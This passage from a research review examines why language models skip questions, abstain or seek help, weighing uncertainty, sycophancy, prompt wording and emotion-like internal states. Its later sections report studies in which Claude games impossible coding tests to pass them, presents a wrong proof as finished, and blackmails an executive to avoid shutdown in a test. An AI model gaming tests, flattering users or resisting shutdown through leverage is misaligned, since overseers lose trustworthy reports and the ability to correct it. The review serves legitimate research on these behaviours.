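The "I abstain" line reduced inconsistent decisions to 2.0%, but that is weak evidence of obedience. Moon used the line with only three thresholds, and a model that always abstained would make no inconsistent decisions.

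In another test, on 50 questions, Moon showed a model its own answer and stated the probability that it was correct, so the model did not have to estimate its confidence. Moon also gave a threshold and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

Moon measured how much less often the models gave the answer when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. The score compares this drop at stated probabilities between 60% and 85%, where the correct choice changes, with the drop at 20%, 40% and 95%, where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Models that react gradually get low scores even with the thresholds in the right places, but a moderately gradual response of that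 kind would still score 0.22, well above the checkpoints' average.

OLMo 3 did respond slightly to the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the final version was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated probability was 55%, 64% and 68%. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate their use of the threshold.

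When Moon left out the question and the answer, the average score rose to 0.182. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with their own answers present, but the threshold changed how often they abstained in the quiz by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. They could partly apply a threshold to a number they were given but hardly applied one to their own confidence.

Training didn't easily fix this. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%, where it answered about 1% of questions. When Moon also asked for a reply of a few words, the model answered 93% to 94%. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with rewards that penalised mistakes, but the variations they tried brought no consistent gains.

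### Does preference training create the response?

Makham attributed the skipping to preference training. For each of the four models, Moon tested a version with instruction tuning only, a version with preference training added, and the released model. This tests Makham's explanation better than Makham's comparison with base Llama, because all of Moon's versions had been trained to follow instructions.

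Under the 75% rule alone, preference training raised OLMo 3's abstention rate from 48% to 70% and SmolLM3's from 7% to 12%. Tulu 3's rate rose from 5% to 6%, and OLMo 2's stayed at 3%. The OLMo 3 result fits Makham's theory fairly well, but the other results give it little support.

The models already responded to the "I abstain" line before preference training. With the line, the instruction-tuned versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 abstained on about 92%, 92% and 97% of questions, compared with 70%, 89% and 96% after preference training. So a model doesn't need preference training to accept an invitation to abstain, and in Tulu 3 that training weakened the response. Instruction tuning might still pass on some effects of preference training if its examples include answers written by other chatbots.

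Preference training also made all four models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. If a model weighs mistakes as heavily as before, becoming more confident should make it skip fewer questions. OLMo 3 skipped more, which could mean that it weighed mistakes more heavily or that it became more responsive to the word "abstain". The comparison is also narrower than it looks, because OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same later training.

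### An option called "Cerulean"

The meaning of the offered word may make little difference. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic questions, and three recent models chose it 34.5% of the time on average. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with a random word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

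Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, even on questions the models can answer. When they removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. But guessing gets 50% on true-or-false questions, so a model that knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest would also get 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 66%. Many of the abstentions could therefore reflect real doubt.

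Some of these abstentions may have been wrong answers. In these logic questions, a statement can be true, false or not settled by the facts given, and "Unknown" is the natural label for the last case. The models gave the question being unanswerable as the reason for at least 94.6% of their abstentions. They may have wrongly concluded that the facts did not settle the statement, and chosen "Cerulean" because no other option expressed that conclusion.

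The models chose the extra option, "Unknown", on only 0.2% to 7.4% of four-option questions. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the four-option questions in Kumaran and colleagues' quiz, where the prompt urged it to be safe rather than sorry. The models and questions differed, but this suggests that the urging mattered more than the fifth option.

Ling and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 on the logic questions. Among the smaller models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" much more often than the base versions. This gap mostly disappeared in the larger models, partly because the larger base models chose "Unknown" more often than the smaller ones. Base Llama's failure to skip anything in Makham's quiz may therefore not be typical of base models.

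### When models abstain too little

Other studies also found strong effects of wording and weak effects of scoring. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of factual questions, down from 97%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%, down from 96.3%. Under a different prompt, which scored both answers and abstentions, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions when asked to state its confidence and 25% when that request was removed. Makham also asked for confidence ratings, which may have affected the number of skips.

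Zong and colleagues also tried extreme scoring rules with GPT-5 mini. A right answer earned one point and abstaining earned 0.4. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100 points raised the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile from 70% to 99.4%, but the share of would-be mistakes that the model avoided by abstaining hardly changed, from 48.1% to 47.4%.

When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned one, the model still answered 67.7% of the questions it would have got right. Since models also answer when doing so must lower their score, consulting an expert at a guaranteed loss doesn't by itself point to a preference for help.

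*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best strategy. If the models had a strong and general dislike of being wrong, they should have abstained.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, made abstaining the only correct choice by removing the right answer from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions. Models could pick a remaining option or reply "ABSTAIN". The stated scoring was 4 points for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. To exclude questions that were too hard for a given model, they looked at those it had solved in all three earlier runs with the right answer present.

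When the prompt gave only the scoring, six models still picked a wrong option on 21.7% to 75.7% of these questions. Adding an instruction to abstain if unsure had mixed effects. An instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct lowered the range to 9.1% to 45.5%. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points changed each model's rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The weak response to the penalty counts less against the models here than in Moon's experiment. With 4 points for a right answer, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 raises the confidence needed to justify answering only from 11% to 33%. Under either penalty, a model should choose an option it is sure is right and abstain if it is sure that none is. The successful instruction also gave the models useful information by warning them that there might be no right answer.

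### What the rate needs to be compared with

A high rate of skipping or asking isn't evidence of either motive until we know how much of it the invitation causes. Comparing it with the rate under a prompt that never mentions the option doesn't settle this, because a model motivated to avoid mistakes may also answer everything if it hasn't been told it can skip. Moon's increase from 4% to 54% when the "I abstain" line was added without a rule could therefore come from the invitation, or from a motive the model previously couldn't act on.

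A better comparison would keep the permission and scoring the same in every prompt but vary how strongly the wording suggests skipping. For Makham's quiz, one prompt could say that lifelines are available, and another could ask the model to report how many it used. If the skips largely disappeared under the first prompt, the suggestive wording would be the better explanation. If they remained under several neutral wordings, it would make sense to look for a motive.

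### Is taking the hint a way of pleasing?

A defender of the eagerness explanation could reply that acting on an implied request is a mild way of pleasing the user. The "I abstain" line may suggest that the user wants some abstentions, just as an offer of lifelines may suggest that the user wants them used. A stronger hint would then mean a larger *g* in the pleaser's rule, so eagerness to please would predict the effect of wording.

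It is reasonable to suspect that a model is trying to please the user when the hint in the offer conflicts with the stated task. A chatbot that uses lifelines after being told to maximise its score may be putting an implied wish above an explicit one. In Moon's prompt with the "I abstain" line but no rule, the model had no score to lose, so abstaining was ordinary compliance. Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, so models that did were following an explicit request.

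The reply also explains nothing if every reaction to wording counts as pleasing, because answering any question would then count too. Eagerness to please explains the model's choices only if they follow what the user appears to want. A user who offers "Cerulean" as an answer to a logic question gives no sign of wanting it chosen. A user who states a 50% threshold has said clearly when to answer, yet Moon's checkpoints abstained about as often at 50% as at 90%. They may have been unable to apply the threshold, so this doesn't prove that they had no wish to please, but a model that responds to a hint and misses a clear instruction pleases the user only by accident, if at all.

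## Does the model ask because it expects the user to like it?

Testing whether a model seeks help to please the user requires changing what the user seems to want while keeping everything else the same, including the question, the model's confidence, the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking. Neither You and colleagues nor Moon varied whether the user seemed to want the model to seek help.

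### Four ways to change the user

Suppose a model can consult an expert who is right 80% of the time, for a deduction of 0.2 points. One version of the prompt says the user enjoys seeing the model check its answers with others, and another says the user finds this annoying. Both repeat that only the points count, so a model trying to maximise its score should ignore the user's preference. A model trying to avoid mistakes should ignore it too, because the preference doesn't make mistakes any better or worse. Only a model trying to please the user has a reason to ask more in the first version. Without the reminder about points, the user's annoyance would in effect be an extra penalty for asking, and a model that asked less would simply be following instructions.

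The experimenter can also change the source of help. Every question to an expert user interrupts them, so the experimenter can have the model ask a search tool with the same accuracy and cost instead. The experimenter can also remove the user entirely by stating in the prompt that a program sets the questions, marks the answers and then deletes them.

| Change to the prompt | Uncertainty avoidance | Eagerness to please | Using whatever is offered |
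|---|---|---|---|
| The user welcomes requests for help | No change | Asks more | No change |
| The user dislikes interruptions | No change | Asks less | No change |
| A tool gives the help instead of the user | No change | Asks more if the user dislikes interruptions, less if they like being asked | No change |
| There is no user | Still asks too much | Excess asking shrinks or stops | Still asks too much |

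The expected change may be small if the model also dislikes mistakes. A model with both tendencies asks when its confidence is below (*a* − *c* + *g* + *L*)/(1 + *L*). If the friendly remark raises *g* from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold rises from 70% to 90% when *L* is 0, but only from 85% to 95% when *L* is 1. If the model's confidence is below 85% on nearly every question, it will ask on nearly every question in both versions, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the user's wishes don't matter.

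### An answer the user will never see

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran the closest experiment to the "no user" condition in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence in which the user endorsed a wrong option. They told the models in one version that the user would see the reply and might respond, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. In both versions, they told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness.

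The user's mistake pulled the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both versions. To check whether the models had ignored the information about who would see the reply, the researchers also gave them a choice that depended on it. For example, one option earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while the other always earned 0.4. The models' choices and their answers to comprehension questions confirmed that they understood who would see the reply and could act on it.

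A model that agrees to win approval in the current conversation should agree less when the user can't see its answer, so this result is good evidence against that motive for factual questions. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing that the model learned in training. Every reply gets a score in preference training, so the model has little practice at distinguishing replies that someone will judge from replies that no one will. A habit learned that way could continue when no one sees the reply. The user also appeared to believe the same wrong answer in both versions, so a model that tries to do what the user wants, whether or not the user sees its answer, would have behaved the same way in both.

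### Who is speaking

If models deferred mainly to please, they should follow the user more than anyone else. Shapira and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to the user, to a friend of the user's and to credible sources such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models followed the user somewhat more often than the friend, but they followed the credible sources far more often than the user. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

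Models that resisted the user's suggestions also resisted good information. On a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them defer less to other sources.

In two small open models, the researchers found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with the user, and set them to zero. The models then agreed less with the user and also learned less from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeated searches for user agreement overlapped by 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to share only some of their mechanisms.

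*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found that in seven of eight models, crediting a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right. A user who claimed to be an expert swayed most of the models less, but that user was only "pretty sure", so the comparison is slightly unfair. The researchers then removed the internal direction associated with each cue. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction lowered agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and with a wrong user by 16.8 points. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with the user by 41.6 points and with the source by 10.8 points. So something specific to the user affects these models, but it could equally be a wish for approval or a record of who made the claim.

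*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) compared a hint labelled "sycophancy" with one presented as leaked data. The "sycophancy" hint credits the answer to "my professor", described as a recognised authority, rather than to the user, so it doesn't directly test whether the model seeks the user's approval. On 100 competition maths problems, GPT-4o got 17.5% right without a hint, 47.9% when the professor gave the correct answer and 70.8% when the correct answer appeared as restricted data. The leaked line asked a research assistant to delete it before prompting the model, so the user apparently didn't intend the model to see it. GPT-4o's greater reliance on this hint is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to please the user. The obvious alternative is that restricted data sounds like an answer key.

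### Advice that contradicts the model

These experiments mostly compare sources without measuring how sure the model was beforehand. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*) did measure this. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from its probabilities. The model then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The researchers sometimes hid the model's first answer from it at this stage.

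With two options and free advice, a model should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing. Yet when Gemma had such an adviser and its first answer was hidden, it switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 77%. The table gives Gemma's threshold at three levels of adviser accuracy, with the values of *g* and *L* that would produce it. The values of *L* assume an error-avoider that doesn't count the adviser's mistakes.

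| Adviser's stated accuracy | Gemma's threshold | Implied *g* | Implied *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 92% | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 96% | 0.26 | 6.5 |

The value of *g* is fairly steady, while *L* rises more than fivefold. When the threshold is near 100%, small changes in it have a large effect on the estimate of *L*, but moving each threshold by three percentage points would still leave the first *L* well below the other two. A fixed bonus for taking advice therefore fits Gemma better than a fixed penalty for its own mistakes.

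That doesn't show that Gemma was trying to please the user, because the advice came from another model and the user expressed no opinion. But the prompt told Gemma it could change its answer, and Gemma might have taken that as a hint that it should. A habit of using whatever it is given would also fit this behavior.

Kumaran and colleagues argue for three reasons that sycophancy alone doesn't explain how Gemma responds to advice. They expected sycophancy to exaggerate the effect of both opposing and supporting advice, but opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice only 1.10 times as far. Gemma also switched answers less when it was more confident. Finally, it followed opposing advice 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time when that answer was shown.

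The second point is weak, because a model trying to please the user would also defer less when it is more confident. The third is stronger. Seeing its own answer gave Gemma no new information about the city or about what anyone wanted, yet it made Gemma much less likely to change that answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the first answer came from a different model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A model that was mainly trying to please would be more likely to favour the user's answer.

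### When the user sounds sure

A user who sounds certain gives a model two reasons to agree: the user is more likely to be right, and more likely to be annoyed by a contradiction. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2025), simulated users suggested right or wrong answers to models, sometimes adding that they were about 20% or 80% sure. The models' accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of the suggestions, and the user's stated confidence changed the size of the effect. Either reason could produce this result, so it doesn't show whether the models agreed because they trusted the user's answer or because they were trying to please the user.

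A user's suggestion also changes the probabilities and ratings from which researchers estimate a model's doubt, so a direct test that measured confidence only after the user spoke would partly measure the user's influence. On one task, where models predicted how unfinished conversations would end, the estimates became more accurate after users made suggestions, once the researchers had refitted them. Their average squared error fell by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points.

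*Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, removed most of the first reason by using topics with no clear right answer, such as relationships and hobbies. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were hardly sycophantic when a user asked a question, but sycophancy rose by 24 percentage points on the graders' scale when the user asserted the same thing instead. It rose further when the user was "convinced", and it was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The last comparison changes little except whose approval is at stake. However, other models did the grading, and the choice of grader affected the scores much more than the topic did.

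*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used questions without a factual answer. It studied social sycophancy, its term for excessive protection of the user's self-image. Across 11 models, replies to requests for advice validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for human replies. Another test used 1,591 accounts of personal conflicts in which readers had sided with the writer. GPT-4o retold each one from the other person's side. On average, the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. A model with unusual moral views could disagree with the readers, but it should still side with only one person. This test is therefore better evidence that models try to please the user than the comparison with human advice, although the retelling may have made the wrongdoer more sympathetic.

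The newest models may have lost much of this tendency. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compared how models judged the same situation when it was told from the user's perspective and when it was told neutrally. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, where 0.5 means that the user's perspective made no difference. Yet Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions on factual questions. If it did so to please users, it should also have leaned towards them in personal disputes, where they have more to gain from its support. Its deference on factual questions is easier to explain as giving too much weight to whatever the prompt contains.

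### Agreeing is different from asking

None of the experiments in the last four parts measures help-seeking. Shapira, Kumar and Chopra, Marioriyad, Sicilia, Kumaran and their colleagues measured whether a model accepts an answer that someone has already given it. AISI and Cheng and colleagues measured agreement and affirmation. In every case the model received the advice or opinion without asking for it, and lost no points for taking it.

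A user who states a belief shows which answer would please them, but offering an expert doesn't show whether the user would like the model to ask. The user could see asking as careful or lazy, so even a very sycophantic model might never ask.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did study asking. It simulates a personal assistant dealing with four users over 99 sessions each. The users differ in how they want the assistant to behave, including when it should ask for missing information, seek confirmation or act alone, and some want different things at work and at home. They reveal these preferences only through their reactions to the assistant. Assistants that searched a store of past conversations were no better at choosing the preferred behaviour than assistants with no memory. Even when the correct preference was available, the model's default behaviour was hard to override.

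This fits poorly with a strong wish to please, since a model with that wish should readily drop a habit once it knows the user dislikes it. But the test measures how well an assistant follows preferences, so an assistant that asks too often might be unsure about the task or have failed to apply what it knew about the user. None of the studies covered here varies whether the user wants the model to ask for help while holding both the model's confidence and the downside of asking fixed.

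### What training could have taught

Preference training can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. Suppose a user gives a false date, and raters compare a reply that corrects it with one that agrees. If 40% of the raters know the right date and choose the correction, while the other 60% choose the more agreeable reply, training pushes the chatbot towards agreeing. Cheng and colleagues found that the datasets developers use for this training reward social sycophancy.

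The same process can teach caution. Suppose the raters instead compare a confident wrong answer with an offer to look up the answer. If most of them spot the mistake, they will prefer the offer, and the chatbot will learn to seek help when it is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, they may prefer the confident answer, and the chatbot will learn to guess. Schwarz (2026) conjectures in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* that pressure against overconfidence in RLHF could contribute to the excessive caution of some forecasting agents.

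Raters can teach a model to ask for help by approving when it does, without the model asking in order to win approval. Almost everything a chatbot learns in preference training, including accuracy, began with someone's approval. The model's motive depends on whether it now asks in response to its own uncertainty or to signs of what the user wants.

Base Llama skipped no puzzles in Makham's quiz, but it may have ignored the lifeline rule, which limits what Makham could learn from it. An experimenter could test this by showing the base model several completed quizzes in which contestants skip hard questions because mistakes lose points, then giving it a new quiz with the same penalty. If it skipped hard questions there and stopped skipping when the penalty was removed, it would have shown that it could use the rule, and its zero skips in Makham's quiz would be informative. If it never skipped,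 with or without the penalty, its behaviour in Makham's quiz would be uninformative.

Even if a base model passed this check, we couldn't infer the chatbot's motive, because later training might have added a dislike of mistakes, a wish to please or just a readiness to accept offers. Moon's comparison of training stages doesn't settle this either, because it didn't vary what the user wanted. A more useful comparison would test the same model with both the welcoming and the irritated user, before and after preference training. If training widened the difference in how often the model asked each user for help, it would have made the model more eager to please. If the model asked both users more often by the same amount, with its confidence and the penalty for asking unchanged, a greater dislike of mistakes would be the more likely explanation.

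## Does discomfort explain more than low confidence?

Makham thought that chatbots skip puzzles to relieve tension, but a model with low confidence and a hidden penalty for mistakes would skip the same puzzles even if it felt no tension. Discomfort is worth adding to the explanation only if it predicts choices that confidence and the penalty don't.

### Three meanings of discomfort

"The model finds errors uncomfortable" may mean only that it acts as if errors were bad for it. Makham sometimes meant only this, comparing the model to a thermostat that "wants" to keep a steady temperature. To support this claim, the model's behaviour has to show that it gives up points to avoid mistakes, and that it doesn't do so because of how the offer is worded or because it misread the rules. Asking for help at a guaranteed loss is weak evidence of this, because models often fail to compare the two scores.

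A stronger claim is that the model has an internal state that works like distress and drives its choice. To support this, a researcher would have to find the state before offering help and show that it predicts help-seeking among questions on which the model is equally confident. If a model that is 60% confident asks for help on 30% of questions when the state is weak and on 50% when it is strong, discomfort might explain the 20-point difference. The researcher would then have to show that changing the state changes help-seeking while confidence stays the same. Confidence must stay the same because steering it is enough to change how often Gemma abstains, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reported.

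The third claim is that the model feels something. The other two claims don't establish this, because a thermostat can act as if cold were something to avoid, and an internal state could affect behaviour as distress does without being felt. Researchers have no agreed test for feeling in a language model. The model's own reports are poor evidence because it learned to describe feelings from human text. Scientists judge whether an animal feels by considering its behaviour together with similarities between its nervous system and ours, but a language model has no nervous system to compare.

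### Giving up points to avoid pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a described feeling can outweigh a score. They told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise their points, which equalled the number chosen. When nothing else was at stake, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

The researchers then added that choosing 3 would bring momentary pain. They rated the pain from 1 to 10 or described it in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another version, choosing 2 brought pleasure. In the table, "switched" means that a model mostly chose 3 when the pain or pleasure was mild and mostly gave up points once it passed a certain intensity.

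| Model | Pain rated by number | Pain described in words | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched | Switched | Almost always chose 3 |
| GPT-4o | Switched | Chose 3 less as pain grew, with no clear switch | Switched |
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched, but went back to 3 for "excruciating" | Switched |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at every intensity | Avoided pain at every intensity | Switched only when words described the pleasure |
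| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Avoided pain at every intensity | Avoided pain at every intensity | Almost always chose 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Avoided pain at every intensity | Avoided pain or refused to play | Often refused to play when words described intense pleasure |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Chose 3 less as pain grew, with no clear switch | Chose 3 | Chose 3 less as rated pleasure grew |

The ninth model, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, often chose 1, which scores less than 2 and avoids no more pain.

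The prompt stated exactly what each number would score, so doubt about the answer can't explain the lost points. The game therefore complements the quizzes, where doubt and any discomfort would rise together. But the researchers supplied the pain in the game, while any discomfort in a quiz would have to come from the question itself. The game doesn't test whether hard questions produce discomfort.

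### Tracing the choice inside one model

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for the source of such choices inside Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model. When choosing 3 brought pain, the model almost never chose 3, however mild the pain. It gave up a point for pleasure in 98% of its clear answers when the prompt rated the pleasure by number, but only once in 400 runs when the prompt described it in words. It gave up a point for pleasure rated 1 out of 10 but not for "exhilarating" pleasure, a difference that is hard to explain by how much it values pleasure.

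Bianco and Shiller trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. The classifiers distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, even from the earliest layers, but every prompt contained either the word "pain" or the word "pleasure", so they only had to detect which word was present. Other simple models estimated the stated intensity fairly well, explaining up to 81% of its variation for pain and 87% for pleasure. Bianco and Shiller tested these models on the same prompts they had used to fit them, so the figures overstate how well the models would do on new prompts.

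They then subtracted the average activity on pain prompts from the average on pleasure prompts and steered the model along the resulting direction. Without steering, the model's average preference for 2 over 3 was equivalent to a 78% chance of choosing 2. At the main site they tested, the strongest push towards pleasure raised this to about 90%, and the strongest push towards pain lowered it to about 42%. Small pushes had almost no effect. Removing the direction lowered the chance only to about 75%, and replacing the activity there with the average for pain or pleasure prompts changed nothing.

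The push towards pain made the model more likely to choose 3, the number that brought pain, although mentioning pain in the prompt had made it avoid 3. This may be because the pain and the pleasure were both reasons to choose 2, so the difference between them doesn't isolate a wish to avoid pain. The study also covered only one model, one prompt template and the first 16 of the network's 42 layers. The model avoided pain at every intensity, so there was no switching point to trace.

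A direction that researchers can detect in a network does not necessarily control what the model does. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), steering Gemma 3 4B along a direction that distinguished two ways of framing a risky choice had no clear effect on how much risk the model took, but the researchers tried steering at only one layer.

### Is the model playing along?

A user who describes a pain presumably expects it to matter, just as a user who offers lifelines may seem to want them used. A model could therefore avoid the pain because the user seems to expect it to. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned how pain motivates people and may use that knowledge when a task seems to call for imitating people. Giving up a point to meet the user's apparent expectation would be closer to eagerness to please than to discomfort.

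Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results don't fit this perfectly. A model that treated every described feeling as a hint should have responded to pleasure as well as pain, but Sonnet gave up points only for pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because developers train models both to pursue the user's goal and to avoid harm, so a model may ignore an offer of pleasure and still refuse to choose pain. Claude 3 Opus refused some games on the grounds that it would not encourage "self-harm or pain, even hypothetically". A rule against harm would also explain why some models avoided even the mildest pain.

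Bianco and Shiller propose replacing the familiar words with symbols. The prompt could say that choosing 3 brings "a momentary feeling of dax", rated 7 out of 10, without saying what dax is. If a model avoids dax as readily as pain, it is probably reacting to the form of the warning. If it avoids dax only after learning that the word means pain, the meaning matters, but the model could still be going along with the prompt's premise.

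### Does anything like anxiety rise with difficulty?

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for emotions that the prompt doesn't supply. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the network's activity associated with an emotion such as "desperate" or "calm".

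They then gave Claude coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one example, the "desperate" vector grew more active as attempts failed, and less active once Claude found a trick that passed the tests. Claude cheated in this way about 5% of the time under the strongest steering away from desperation, and about 70% of the time under the strongest steering towards it. Steering towards calm reduced cheating.

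This is good evidence that an emotion-like state can affect behaviour, but it doesn't fit Makham's account of skipping very well. Saying that the task was impossible would have been much like passing on a puzzle Claude couldn't solve, and desperation made Claude less likely to say it. The result fits better with Makham's other experiment, in which a chatbot worked backwards from false answers to justify them.

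Vectors closer to anxiety also respond to something like doubt. Sofroniew and colleagues searched records of Claude's training for strong vector activity and found the "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors active in passages where Claude kept rechecking its answers. But they chose these passages because the vectors were active, and did not compare the activity with difficulty or confidence. Claude had also written that it was second-guessing itself, so the vectors may only reflect those words.

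There is some evidence that nervousness makes a model more restrained. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, steering it away from nervousness made blackmail more common. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering shifted the decision criterion of a model that assesses hazards from images and text. If a similar shift raised the threshold for seeking help without changing confidence, it would support the idea that discomfort explains more than low confidence does.

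Steering might also help separate discomfort from eagerness to please. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it towards "desperate" or "afraid" had mixed effects. An experimenter could give a steered model a quiz with lifelines and measure its confidence separately. If steering towards "nervous" increased skipping and steering towards "loving" didn't, discomfort would be the better explanation.

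### Whose emotion is it?

Even a vector that is more active on hard questions might not represent the model's own state. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and Claude itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that evidence of a model's own emotion would have to track the system's own history and circumstances, beyond what human ideas about emotion can explain. The prompt for Makham's earlier quiz described it as designed for students, so a "nervous" vector active during that quiz might represent how a student would feel.

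Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. People use emotional words to describe situations, so a "desperate" vector could be tracking a situation in which someone is running out of options. Peiris cites Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" vector became more active while the model was failing to prove something unprovable, then less active when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as the model presented the finished proof, although the proof was wrong. Peiris thinks this fits a change of situation better than an emotion. But people also feel relieved when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem, so the example doesn't clearly favour either view.

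Another of Peiris's examples is more persuasive. Steering towards negative emotions such as paranoia made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, and so did steering towards the personality trait "perfectionist". Both may just signal a situation that calls for care. In a quiz, a similar vector might represent only that the question is risky and that the model can skip it. That could still influence skipping, but calling it distress wouldn't help explain why the model skips.

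### Distress that models express

Some models write as if distressed. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks including unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. In conversations with eight replies, the average score for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 5.5 on the last. The puzzle was just as impossible at the start, so most of the frustration seems to have come from repeated failure and rejection rather than from difficulty alone.

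Expressed distress is a poor predictor of which models seek help. Only Google's Gemma and Gemini models often reached a distress score of 5 or more, while Claude, GPT and Grok models almost never did. Yet Makham reported skipping by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Gemma 3 27B abstained less than the other three models in the four-phase confidence experiment. However, that experiment didn't include repeated rejection, and a model can be in a distress-like state without expressing it. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation, it cheated more without sounding desperate.

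Makham blamed preference training for the tension, but the training that turns a base model into a chatbot doesn't always increase expressed distress. Soligo and colleagues had base models and their chatbot versions continue the same partly written replies. The base models expressed similar amounts of frustration. The chatbot version of Gemma expressed more than its base model, while those of Qwen and OLMo expressed less.

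The researchers also reduced Gemma's distress by training it on 280 pairs of replies, each with a calm reply marked as better than a frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss of ability on maths and reasoning tests. Checks of the network's activity suggested that the internal signs of negative emotion had weakened too. A good test of Makham's theory would be to give both versions of Gemma the same quiz with lifelines. If the calmer version skipped less at the same confidence, distress would be a plausible cause of the skipping.

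### Condescension and higher stakes

In Makham's informal trials, condescension or the threat of a public admission of inferiority reportedly increased skipping. These trials are mainly useful as ideas for an experiment.

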